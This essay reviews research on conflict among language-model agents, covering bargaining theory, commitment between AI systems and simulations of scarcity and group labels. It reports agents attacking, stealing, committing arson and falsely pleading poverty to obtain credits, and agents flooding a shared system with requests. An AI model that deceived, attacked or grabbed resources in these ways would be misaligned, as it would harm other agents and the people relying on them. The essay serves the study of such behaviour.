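An example with 10 units each shows why. A defender that spends nothing keeps all 10 only if the attacker stays peaceful, so it keeps 3.7 on average. A defender that spends 6.3 is safe from any attack worth making and keeps 3.7 for certain. The defender therefore gains nothing on average by leaving itself open. If defenders did so often, attackers could take everything with a token attack, and peaceful rounds would become rarer.

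Real players spend even more than this. De Dreu and colleagues report that people with 10 units frequently put in more than 6, though in theory they never should, and that conflict reduces the two sides' joint earnings by about 40%. They suggest that attackers are too optimistic about winning, and that defenders assume the worst about their rivals because they would lose so much if they were wrong.

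The software company could easily overlook the time spent guarding against attacks. The reliability group might spend hours each day backing up its settings, checking its bookings and watching the test machines, while the speed group never touches any of them. The log would show no attacks, but those hours would not have gone into the release.

Conditions outside the game also affect attackers more than defenders. *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* reports a related experiment in which average contributions to attack rose from 7.8 to 11.0 when the attackers' environment became unpredictable, a larger rise than the change in the value of winning would explain. The unpredictability had few effects on defence.

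These experiments are better for measuring the losses from having no deal than for explaining why deals fail, because the rules didn't allow the two sides to make one. Letting the attackers accept a payment to stay peaceful would test the bargaining view more directly, especially if the researchers varied whether the agreement was binding.

### Whether advanced AI would bargain better

Unlike states and people, a computer program can show a rival its own code or make a copy of itself for the rival to inspect. If private information and broken promises are the causes of fighting, advanced AI systems might avoid most fights.

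*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that a one-sided promise to cooperate cannot bring about mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The other player still does best by defecting. A conditional promise can work, however. Suppose each software group runs a program that leaves its rival's bookings alone if, and only if, it can read the rival's program and confirm that it will do the same. A group that switched to a more aggressive program would immediately lose its protection, so neither group would have a reason to switch.

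Readable programs can also help when agents have private information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that reveal a secret only if the other side commits to a particular agreement. It proves that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach outcomes without a mediator where no alternative would be better for everyone.

For example, the reliability group could let a copy of itself and a copy of the speed group examine each other in isolation. The copies would report only the reliability group's 90% chance of winning, not what the key is or where the group found it. The speed group would then offer at least 80 hours without learning enough to revoke the key.

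Clifton's essay, part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), gives three reasons why even very capable systems might not use these methods. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and a system that stops to do so may fall behind its rivals. AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. Some systems may be so complex that a rival could learn how willing they are to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of them.

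The last problem already exists in a simpler form, because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of weights, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do in a dispute. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* adds that revealing source code may be impractical, and that different systems may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats the difficulty of interpreting AI systems as a cause of conflict between AI and people, because neither side could reliably judge the other's strength.

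Language-model agents have instructions in plain words that they could show each other. This would have helped the coding agents that mistook each other for saboteurs. But an agent could show false instructions, so the other side would need a way to check that they were real.

The more serious objection is that commitment can itself cause fights. Suppose each software group can bind itself to fight unless it gets at least 70 of the 100 GPU-hours. If only one group does this, the other gives in and takes 30. If neither does, they split the hours 50–50. If both do, they fight and end up with 10 each.

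A group that makes the commitment gets 70 hours if its rival stays flexible and 10 if its rival also commits. A group that stays flexible gets 50 hours if its rival does too and 30 if its rival commits. Committing is therefore the better choice if a group thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to commit. If both groups think so, both commit and are bound to a fight neither wanted. A group that commits first and proves it to the other gets 70 hours, so both have a reason to commit early, before they know much about each other.

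More honesty and more reliable promises would not prevent this outcome, because it happens when both groups keep their word. Clifton therefore argues that the risk of incompatible commitments remains however well agents can commit or disclose information. Making commitments somewhat more credible could even increase the losses from conflict, because agents may make more threats when their threats are believable.

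Conditional commitments offer a partial answer. Along with its demand, each of two agents could commit to a second procedure for resolving any clash between their demands, and a third if that one fails. Agents can also agree in advance to make any fight less harmful. Both ideas work only if the agents think of the problem before they bind themselves, and the agents must still choose compatible procedures.

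Researchers have not settled which effect is larger. Hammond and colleagues list two research directions for the same risk, limiting agents' power to commit and making agents transparent to each other. The two could work together if agents could commit only to promises that depend on the other side's cooperation, though such promises are hard to separate from threats. "I will leave your bookings alone if you leave mine alone" is a promise, but it also implies a threat to cancel the bookings of a group that breaks the deal.

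Most of this theory assumes that no higher authority can enforce a deal. The software company has that authority over its own ten agents, because it can set a split of the GPU-hours and shut down any agent that violates it. The theory applies more directly if the company never checks how the agents treat each other, or if the two groups belong to different companies that share a data centre and have no common boss.

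## Whether scarcity, values or group labels drive hostility

The software company could try to stop its groups fighting by buying 40 more GPU-hours, by hiding which group each agent belongs to, or by telling all ten agents to weigh reliability and speed in the same way. If scarcity causes the hostility, the extra hours should end it. If group labels cause it, hiding the groups should help even while hours are short. If clashing values cause it, the groups will keep fighting with plenty of hours until someone changes their instructions. (The bargaining view doesn't pick a side here, because it explains why disputes turn into fights, whatever the dispute is about.)

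To find out which view is right, researchers have to vary one factor and hold the others fixed. Several have tried, but none had two groups share a resource that was actually scarce.

### Agents told that they felt threatened

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) put 25 language-model agents in a simulated town and randomly split them into groups of 12 and 13. The agents had jobs and personalities, and for three simulated days they planned their own time, moved around and talked.

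The researchers varied whether agents believed the other group posed a realistic threat (to safety and resources) and whether they believed it posed a symbolic threat (to values and traditions). To instill each belief, they continually inserted statements such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" into what each agent perceived and remembered. To remove it, they inserted statements denying the threat. They ran each of the four combinations ten times, and a second language model judged which actions were hostile to the other group.

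The effects come from a regression in which a coefficient *b* multiplies the rate of hostile acts by e^*b*. If each threat counts as 0 when absent and 1 when present, the published coefficients imply these rates:

| Threat | Sum of coefficients | Hostile acts, relative to no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1.00 |
| Symbolic only | 0.16 | 1.17 |
| Realistic only | 0.33 | 1.39 |
| Both | 0.33 + 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.34 | 1.40 |

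A threat to values raised hostility by about 17% on its own, but added almost nothing when agents already felt that their safety and resources were in danger.

Symbolic threat raised in-group bias more than realistic threat did (0.39 against 0.28), and it affected hostile acts almost entirely through that bias. Realistic threat also increased hostility directly. This fits the idea that favouritism and attack are separate and can have different causes.

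Hostility showed little sign of escalating. Hostile acts peaked early and then declined, even though the statements continued. More hostility in one hour predicted only slightly more in the next (0.04).

Friendly contact between the groups predicted less hostility in the following hour, with a coefficient of −0.46. This coefficient isn't directly comparable with those for the threats, because contact was measured as a rate and the threats were either present or absent. The agents started these contacts themselves, and the threat conditions did not affect how often they did so. At Robbers Cave, by contrast, meals and films only gave the boys occasions to jeer and throw food. The results may differ because Abdurahman and colleagues counted only contact that was not hostile, so they would have counted a shared meal that ended in a food fight as hostility. They also did not assign contact at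 random, and some agents may have been friendlier at certain times.

The ranking of the two threats depends on the measure. The researchers also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. For each threat, they subtracted the average activations for the no-threat statements from those for the statements that asserted the threat. Adding the resulting pattern to the model's activations made its responses more hostile by 0.78 standard deviations for symbolic threat and 0.55 for realistic threat, the reverse of the order in the town.

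The larger problem is that nothing in the town was scarce. For the software company, this would be like telling every reliability agent that it strongly feels threatened by the speed group while GPU-hours sat unused. The realistic-threat statements also mixed resources with physical safety, so the extra hostility may have been mostly about danger. The researchers chose a model from the French company Mistral because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 refused to be hostile or showed no hostility in preliminary tests. The experiment therefore shows how a compliant model behaves when its instructions describe it as threatened, but it doesn't show that a shortage would make an agent feel threatened.

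### Visible labels and a cap on cooperation

Abdurahman and colleagues kept the group labels visible throughout, but Lee varied them. Lee's simulations had 20 agents in two groups with meaningless names, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a randomly chosen partner and could compliment, cooperate with or criticise it, offer it an alliance, gossip to it about another agent, or stay neutral.

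Every agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5. Under fixed rules, cooperating raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.20, a compliment raised it by 0.15, criticism lowered it by 0.15, and a neutral response left it unchanged. Agents saw their own scores before each decision.

Lee ran the simulation 20 times per condition on each of six small open models. In the first condition, agents could not see which group their partners belonged to. In the second, they could. In the third, which Lee called scarcity, they could see the groups but could use cooperation and alliance offers only twice in every ten of their own turns. The software replaced any further attempts with a neutral response. The table gives average trust in the in-group minus average trust in the out-group at the end:

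| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels visible, cooperation capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| LLaMA | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

Visible labels produced favouritism in all six models. Even when the only labels agents saw were their own and their current partner's, between 34% and 80% of the effect remained. Some of that effect may come from past turns rather than the labels themselves, because the agents also saw trust scores shaped by those turns, and Chen found that agents copy what they have seen their group do.

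The cap did not significantly increase favouritism in any of the six models, and average favouritism fell in all of them. Lee tested only for a rise, so the tests cannot confirm that the fall was real. At face value, the result counts against the scarcity view, but there are two reasons to discount it.

The cap limits how fast trust can grow. Suppose an agent meets five team-mates and five outsiders, cooperates with every team-mate and stays neutral towards every outsider. Without a cap, it adds 5 × 0.20 = 1.00 of trust in its own group and none in the other. With the cap, only two of the five cooperative acts go through, so it adds 0.40. The gap in trust between the groups shrinks by 60%, even though the agent favours its own group as much as before. The agent could make up some of the difference with compliments, which had no limit.

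This probably explains OLMo's results, since it cooperated in 68% of its turns without the cap and about 23% with it. It cannot explain LLaMA's, because LLaMA hardly ever used the capped actions. LLaMA complimented its partners in about 85% of turns without the cap and 93% with it, which left little room to favour some partners over others. Telling LLaMA about a budget may have changed its behaviour even though the budget never ran out.

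The other reason is that the cap did not make the groups rivals. Each agent had its own allowance, so a Kappa agent that used up its two cooperative acts left no fewer for the Tilon agents. In the software company, this would be like letting each agent do two favours in every ten meetings, rather than making both groups draw on the same 100 GPU-hours. Lee acknowledges that the experiment, unlike Sherif's, had no prize to compete for.

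### Favouritism that a count of hostile acts misses

Lee's agents could harm each other by criticising or gossiping, so the study is more informative about hostility than experiments where agents can only give or withhold points. Neither act became more common in any model when group labels became visible, but the agents were kinder to their own group. Qwen3 complimented team-mates 14.6 percentage points more often than it complimented outsiders, and cooperated with team-mates 15.8 percentage points more often. It gave outsiders more neutral responses.

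When labels became visible to LLaMA agents, no type of action changed its share of the total by more than 0.6 percentage points. The bias was in who received each action, so an auditor who only counted actions of each type would have missed it.

Suppose the reliability group answers 100 requests for help in a week, 50 from its own members and 50 from the speed group. If the split later becomes 65 and 35, the log still shows 100 answers and no cancelled bookings. The company would see the change only if it sorted the answers by the requesting agent's group. It would then have to check whether the urgency of the requests explained the change.

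Caticha and colleagues point out that testing each agent alone may detect its bias but cannot show whether a population of these agents will split along group lines, split in some other way or fail to form stable camps.

Lee also ran a version in which the prompt told agents that the groups were competing and that sticking together could help them. Under the neutral prompt, visible labels had been enough to give Qwen3 a trust gap of 0.100 in favour of its team-mates, but it had almost never gossiped. Under the competitive prompt, the gap fell to 0.049, while Qwen3 began to gossip, and did so 7.4 percentage points more often to outsiders than to team-mates. Its hostility rose as its favouritism fell, which suggests that the two are distinct. LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma responded to the competitive prompt by complimenting almost everyone.

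### Attacks when food runs out

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested agents under a real shortage by adapting Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents search a grid for food. The agents used energy each turn and died when they ran out. The prompt listed the available actions, including killing a nearby agent to take its energy, but gave the agents no goal.

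In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food available. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller models never attacked. One of the smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. All eight models faced the same shortage, so it cannot explain why only some of them attacked.

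Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression reflected a real survival instinct rather than game-playing, but the model could equally have been playing a different part in each version. Every rate they report is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model and prompt. They did not repeat the two-agent test with plenty of food, so their results don't show how much of the violence came from the shortage.

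In *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues put 50 GPT-4o-mini agents into a similar world but varied the average food density across six levels, from 0.5 to 3 units per square. Agents could attack their neighbours. The agent with more food nearly always won, and the winner took all the loser's food, while the loser died. Each agent also had a visible number between −1 and 1, which its offspring inherited with small changes. According to the agents' prompt, a larger difference between two agents' numbers made them more aggressive towards each other.

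Agents chose to attack in about 4–5% of decisions where food was scarce and 2–3% where it was plentiful. The difference between an agent's numbers and its neighbours' had a much smaller effect, explaining less than 0.1% of the variation in whether agents attacked. That difference averaged 0.645 for agents that attacked and 0.606 for those that did something else.

This is the best evidence so far that a real shortage makes language-model agents attack more often, and that a visible difference between agents doesn't necessarily do so. GPT-4o-mini had not attacked at all in Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test, which shows how little a handful of trials can reveal about rare behaviour. But the visible difference in Moroni and colleagues' world was a number on a sliding scale. The agents had no groups to be loyal to, and all of them had the same instructions.

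### Shortage without sides

A shortage can also do damage without making agents hostile. Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave five agents a supply of energy that shrank as they generated text. They regained energy by answering exam questions, with more for harder ones. If several agents solved the same question, they split the reward. Agents discussed their plans before choosing a question. An agent that ran out of energy shut down unless another donated some.

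Among agents instructed to maximise their own energy, clashes over the same job rose from 12.8 to 17.2 per run when the researchers cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round. The researchers had expected the agents to struggle, but the three on the smallest models still survived all 30 rounds in every run. With only five runs per condition, the rise in clashes could be due to chance. Six jobs were also enough for each of the five agents to have one. Only the better jobs, which were the hard ones, were in short supply, falling from four to two.

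Taking away the discussion had a larger effect than taking away half the jobs. When agents had all 12 jobs available but couldn't talk, clashes rose to 21.0 per run. Part of this increase occurred simply because agents that didn't talk saved energy, stayed active longer and attempted more jobs.

Hansen and colleagues also let agents spend 10 energy to sabotage a job so that it gave no reward to anyone. Across all the runs, only one agent did this, four times. This is limited reassurance, because the researchers tested sabotage only with all 12 jobs available, and spoiling one of them does little to hold back four rivals. Sabotage also used up the agent's turn. When each agent pursued its own interests, the agents more often used a subtler tactic of advising several others to take the same job, which would have split those agents' reward.

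Changing the goal altered behaviour more clearly than changing the number of jobs. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated any in the main experiment. When the goal was to maximise the total energy of all five, 29% of one agent's actions were donations. The donations mostly revived the two agents that wasted the most energy, and every agent then used more energy than it gained.

Agents can have the same aim without sharing a goal. The selfish agents in Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherer society had identical aims, but each agent's aim was to benefit itself, and they attacked each other although their prompt did not call for it.

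An Anthropic experiment is the clearest example of agents causing damage without being split into opposing groups. The agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. Those that had no other way to coordinate wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

This is overload, meaning that total demand exceeded the system's capacity. An agent that asks more often may get in sooner, so each has a reason to ask more, and copies of one model are likely to start doing so at the same time. To an observer, the flood of requests would look like an attack meant to bring the system down. If the software company's test machines received this many requests, the company could check which agents were being blocked. An overload should block the reliability group's own members about as often as the speed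 group's, while a group conflict should block the speed group's members more often.

### What each study called scarcity

These studies seem to disagree about scarcity partly because they use the word for different things:

| Study | Shortage or threat | Groups | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdurahman and colleagues | Statements that the other group threatens safety and resources | Two, always visible | Hostile acts and in-group bias |
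| Lee | A personal limit on cooperative acts | Two, hidden or visible | Trust, and who received each act |
| Masumori and Ikegami | No food for two agents | None | Attacks and sharing |
| Moroni and colleagues | Six levels of food density | None, but a visible inherited number | Attacks |
| Hansen and colleagues | Six jobs instead of twelve for five agents | None | Clashes over jobs, and survival |
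| Anthropic | Limited bandwidth | None | Requests made and jobs accepted |

Researchers have studied groups and shortages of a shared resource separately, but not together. Trained agents in the Gathering game attacked more when apples were scarce, but they were not divided into groups.

Visible labels reliably cause favouritism, at least in small models, but Lee found no sign that they cause attacks by themselves. Attacks became more common when food ran short or when agents were told in the prompt that they were in danger, though the choice of model often mattered more than either. The evidence that values drive hostility is the most limited. Symbolic threat had only a weak effect on hostile acts, and none of these studies gave two groups different standards to pursue. In Anthropic's experiment with three programming languages, agents with incompatible instructions attacked each other without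 any labels, but each agent acted alone rather than as part of a group.

### The missing experiment

No study described here crosses a real shortage, visible labels and differing aims while measuring both favouritism and attacks. The software company's ten agents could serve as the design. The researchers would vary three factors:

- **Shortage:** the agents share either 100 GPU-hours or the 140 they want.
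- **Labels:** agents either see which group each of the others belongs to or do not.
- **Aims:** all ten agents balance reliability and speed in the same way, or five prioritise reliability and five prioritise speed.

This gives eight combinations. To measure favouritism, the researchers would sometimes give an agent a spare hour and two equally urgent requests, one from each group. Adding requests from an agent in no group would show whether the first agent was helping its own group or shunning the other. To measure attacks, they would let agents cancel each other's bookings and record who cancelled whose. They would also record how much of the release got finished, since that is what the company cares about.

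The aims are the hardest factor to isolate. If every agent in one group wants speed and every agent in the other wants reliability, an agent that helps its team-mates could be responding to their shared label or their shared aim. The researchers should mix the aims within each group, so that two agents can share a label, an aim, both or neither. They could then add conditions in which labels and aims coincide, as they do in the company. Each agent would also need its own copy of the test settings. Otherwise, giving agents different aims would also make control of the settings scarce.

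If the group labels are hidden, the agents' individual names would also have to change regularly, because Chen's agents kept favouring team-mates whose names they recognised. The researchers should avoid telling agents that they feel threatened or that differences breed aggression, and should try several wordings, because a single sentence changed how GPT-4o behaved.

If scarcity is the main cause, attacks should rise when hours run short, with or without labels. If labels are the main cause, agents should favour their own group and attack others even when 140 hours are available. If values are the main cause, agents should cancel the bookings of those with a different aim, including team-mates. The causes may also combine. For example, agents might attack only when hours are short, and choose their targets by label. Only an experiment that varies both scarcity and labels could detect this.

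Such an experiment is practical. Abdurahman and colleagues ran a second set of 160 simulations across 16 combinations of conditions, also varying the groups' sizes and the distance between them. The same number of simulations would allow 20 for each of the eight combinations in this experiment.

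## Whether more capable agents in real use would fight

Running all ten agents on a stronger model might end the rivalry between the software company's groups, and two findings give this some support. In Anthropic's turf war, its newest model ended nearly every conflict in a truce, and Chen found that stronger models often judge others by their individual records rather than their group. But a stronger agent is also better at locking out a rival, and agents that all predict demand in the same way may crowd the same machine at once. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, and researchers disagree about how far it applies to agents doing real work.

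### Seven small models and one resource

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, simulated devices that share a resource without communicating, such as electric cars that need charging slots. The resource can serve C of the N agents at a time and is overloaded if more than C request it in the same round. In the main experiment, N was 7 and C ranged from 1 to 6.

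The agents ran on six language models with 124 to 410 million parameters (one model served two agents). These are far smaller than the models that companies use for coding, and they did not reason about the resource in words. Each round had four steps:

1. The model reads how many agents made requests in recent rounds, as a list such as "3,1,2,4,", and gives a probability for each possible next number.
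2. Johnson's program adds up the probabilities of the numbers from 0 to C. The total, q, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be no overload.
3. The program combines q with the agent's disposition p, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how closely the agent follows the forecast. The agent requests the resource with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).
4. An agent scores +1 if it made a request and there was no overload, or if it held back and there was one. Otherwise it scores −1.

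Suppose seven agents share two test machines, and their models predict a 70% chance of two or fewer requests. An agent with p = 0.83 requests a machine with probability 0.83 × 0.7 + 0.17 × 0.3 = 63%. An agent with p = 0.17, which mostly does the opposite of what the forecast suggests, requests one with probability 37%.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | p changes with experience | Tribes |
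|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

When the resource was scarce, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 had the most. When it was plentiful, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overloads. The ranking flipped near C/N = 0.5, including in runs with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations (C/N = 0.29) should run identical, cheap software, while seven cars sharing five stations (0.71) should run different models that learn.

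The comparison favors level 1 more than it appears to, because Johnson built the level 1 agents to make requests independently with probability C/N, which makes average demand equal to capacity. The agents at higher levels never see C or N. The result under scarcity therefore shows that random requests with a well-chosen probability can beat learning without that information, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence makes things worse. The models at the higher levels were also about the same size, so "sophistication" here means variety, learning and tribes, and has little to do with how well an agent can reason.

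### Tribes that neither help nor fight

The tribes at level 5 come from a separate program that Johnson added to the models. It gives each agent a loyalty to its current tribe, based on how well the members do. When loyalty falls too low, the agent moves to the tribe whose disposition is closest to its own. Within about 50 rounds, the seven agents usually settled into two tribes of three with opposite dispositions and one agent on its own.

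Johnson explains the effect of tribes through the variance of demand, or how widely the number of requests varies around its average. If *k* agents always act together and make requests half the time, they add either *k* requests or none, and their variance is *k*²/4. The variances of independent blocs add up. Seven agents acting independently therefore have a variance of 7/4, two blocs of three and a single agent have (3² + 3² + 1²)/4 = 19/4, and one bloc of seven has 7²/4 = 49/4.

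Lower variance makes the worst overloads smaller but does not always make overloads less frequent. With two test machines, the herd of seven overloads them in half of rounds, with seven requests each time. The two blocs of three overload them in three-quarters of rounds, though usually with three or four requests. The sums of squares therefore do not fully explain how often each level overloads the resource.

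The tribes' opposite dispositions explain the flip near 0.5. One tribe tends to make requests while the other holds back, so demand stays around three or four requests, which is too many for two machines but fits easily on five. With 15 agents, adding tribes cut the overload rate by about 12 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 and raised it by about 9 points at C/N = 0.67.

Johnson's agents cannot share anything with a tribe-mate or do anything to an outsider, so their tribes are just clusters of agents that behave alike. It is therefore misleading that Johnson compares them to the stranded boys in William Golding's novel *Lord of the Flies*, who split into violent factions. Johnson acknowledges that it is unknown whether agents would form similar groups without the added program.

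With C = 1, agents in the tribe that followed the forecasts "won" 84% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they profited at others' expense. Agents also win by holding back during an overload, and the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. It was usable in only 8.5%, so at least about nine-tenths of those wins must have come from staying away.

### Larger models in the same game

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave a similar game to groups of three or four models that can reason about it. They told the agents the number of agents, the capacity and the scoring rule, showed them recent attendance, and gave most of them a personality such as "cautious" or "optimistic". With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models from the same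 three companies did so in 53.8%. Four agents deciding by coin flip would do so in 31.25%.

Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models do worse because they reason alike and therefore act together. If any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of demand is

Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

where p is now each agent's chance of making a request. For ten agents that make requests half the time, a correlation of only 0.2 raises the variance from 2.5 to 7.

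Their own data point to a simpler cause, which is that many agents made too many requests. In some runs, three agents with the same personality shared a capacity of one. Their choices were nearly uncorrelated, but the overload rate was 25% for cautious agents, 70% for contrarians, 81% for trend-followers and 89% for optimists. Three agents that each independently made requests 80% of the time would cause an overload in 90% of rounds.

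The gap between cautious and optimistic agents is more than three times the gap between large and small models. Mori and Johnson admit that the large-model and small-model runs may have had different mixes of personalities, which could explain the gap between model sizes. They also report no margins of error. I would not conclude from this experiment that stronger models cause more overloads, although neither size of model did better than a coin flip.

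Another of their figures is hard to reconcile with the headline result. With four agents and a capacity of two, an overload occurs only when at least three of the four agents make requests. An overload rate of 72.5% therefore means that the average agent made a request during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent runs with large models into a category whose members did this in only 21% of rounds on average.

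That category is one of three "tribes": Aggressive, Conservative and Opportunistic. After the experiment, the researchers used an algorithm to sort 154 agents from 43 separate runs into these tribes. Most members of a tribe never played in the same game. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the other players were language models. A software company whose agents all request a test machine at nine o'clock has this problem even if the agents are all on the same side.

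### Ten agents in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a much richer simulation built by their company, Emergence AI. Ten agents live in a town for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for moving, talking, writing and voting. Their energy falls constantly, and they die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which are scarce. Each agent starts with three and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve them. The agents can also pass laws. They can punch or threaten each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings. These four acts are crimes under the simulation's rules, but nothing enforces those rules.

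The researchers ran five versions of the town, four with a single model and one with a mixture. The crime counts below come from the company's blog post, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the deceptions are false statements that the researchers confirmed against the town's records:

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
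| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The Claude agents committed no crimes and passed dozens of laws, but they deceived each other more than the agents in any other town. Typically, an agent with credits to spare claimed that it had none and would die unless somebody sent it one. The count overstates how often this happened, because a false plea sent to five agents counts as five deceptions. Still, an auditor looking only for violence would have missed that the agents were competing for credits by lying.

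The Grok agents all died within four days, but probably not in a war. Agents in this town could die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the logs in *Guardrails Between Agents* and concluded that lack of energy appeared to be the cause. The GPT-5-mini agents also died out, after committing only two crimes, because they failed to do what they needed to survive.

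Some agents changed their behaviour in the mixed town. A Claude agent called Kade had committed no crimes in 1,826 actions among other Claudes. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. Kade's three offences in 4,122 actions are weak evidence for a general rule, but they fit the pattern of escalation.

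The towns differed greatly, but the differences can't be used to rank the models by capability, since Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models rather than each company's best. They ran each version several times and say that the overall pattern held, but they published figures from only one run of each. The paper reports 237 crimes in the mixed town and the blog post reports 352, so even those figures are uncertain.

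Hyland-Wood and colleagues show how misleading a single run can be. They could not get Emergence AI's software, so they built a smaller version of the town and ran its agents on a newer Grok model. In one set of five runs with identical rules, the number of crimes ranged from 2 to 123.

The original towns also had no opposing groups. The researchers counted crimes by agent, and in the mixed town two Gemini agents committed 91% of them.

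### Agents that play the part they are given

Some of the violence may have come from agents following their instructions. The prompt in Emergence World told every agent to keep up its influence, and listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, although it added that violence was criminal. The arson tool's description told agents to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". One agent, Anchor, was officially a conflict mediator, but its profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested physical confrontations.

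In the rebuilt town, the agent Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had raised the rewards for crime until the town was violent enough to study, so their totals are weak evidence of how violent Grok agents would otherwise be. But the other nine agents ran on the same model with the same rewards and rarely committed crimes.

Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the original mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute the difference to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. But Grok played all ten characters in its own town and only three in the mixed one, where Gemini played Anchor, so some of the improvement could have come from giving Grok calmer characters.

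But the prompt can't be the only cause, because Claude also played Anchor, in a town with no crime. In the mixed town, Gemini's Anchor committed 3 of the 237 crimes. A provocative role seems to produce violence only in some models.

The rebuilt town also provides a rare test of whether agents choose whom to attack by visible group membership. Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents among three organisations and made membership visible to everyone. In five of these runs, their software blocked crimes by all agents except those in Anchor's organisation. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 against its three team-mates and 32 against the six outsiders. If it had chosen victims at random, it would have attacked team-mates about 24 times. Its team-mates filed complaints, as outsiders did. The outsiders tried to attack members of Anchor's organisation only five times, compared with six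 times in runs where the software blocked everyone's crimes.

These organisations had no conflicting aims and were not competing for a prize, so the runs don't fully test how scarcity might lead to group conflict. They do show that a group name alone doesn't necessarily turn a quarrelsome agent against outsiders.

### Stories the models have already read

A deeper objection, which neutral prompts would not answer, is that language models were trained on the research these simulations imitate. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) criticise an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which randomly paired agents each picked a letter. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Over many rounds, the whole population settled on one letter, which Ashery and colleagues presented as the spontaneous emergence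 of a social convention.

Barrie and Törnberg object that the researchers' code narrowed each agent's options after a successful match, which pushed the agents towards agreement. The same objection applies to Johnson's tribes, which also come from a rule in the code.

The other objection is "data leakage", meaning that the answer was already in the models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating the same move as the best choice after a match. Many also predicted that the population would converge. Agents with this knowledge could have been reproducing a known result rather than working out a convention for themselves, and their behaviour would look the same either way. Disguising the game with strange symbols would probably not help, because the model could still recognise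 its structure.

Group conflict is even more prone to this problem because Robbers Cave and the minimal group experiments are in many textbooks. A prompt that puts agents in two named groups with too few resources resembles the start of a familiar story, and a language model may continue it with conflict between the groups.

Missing controls are another concern. According to Chen, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) found that 90% of studies of language-model societies broke at least one of the paper's principles of validity. It also found that most of the group effects it examined vanished or reversed under proper controls. Chen also cites Muralidharan and colleagues, who argue that researchers who claim a behaviour has emerged should remove the suspected mechanism and check that the behaviour goes away.

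*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends Ashery and colleagues' study against the leakage charge. It accepts that leakage may spoil some experiments but denies that it rules out real collective behaviour. The study also found that populations developed collective biases, and that a large enough minority could change a convention. An agent that knows everyone will eventually agree still doesn't know which letter they will agree on, so at least part of the outcome has to come from the interaction.

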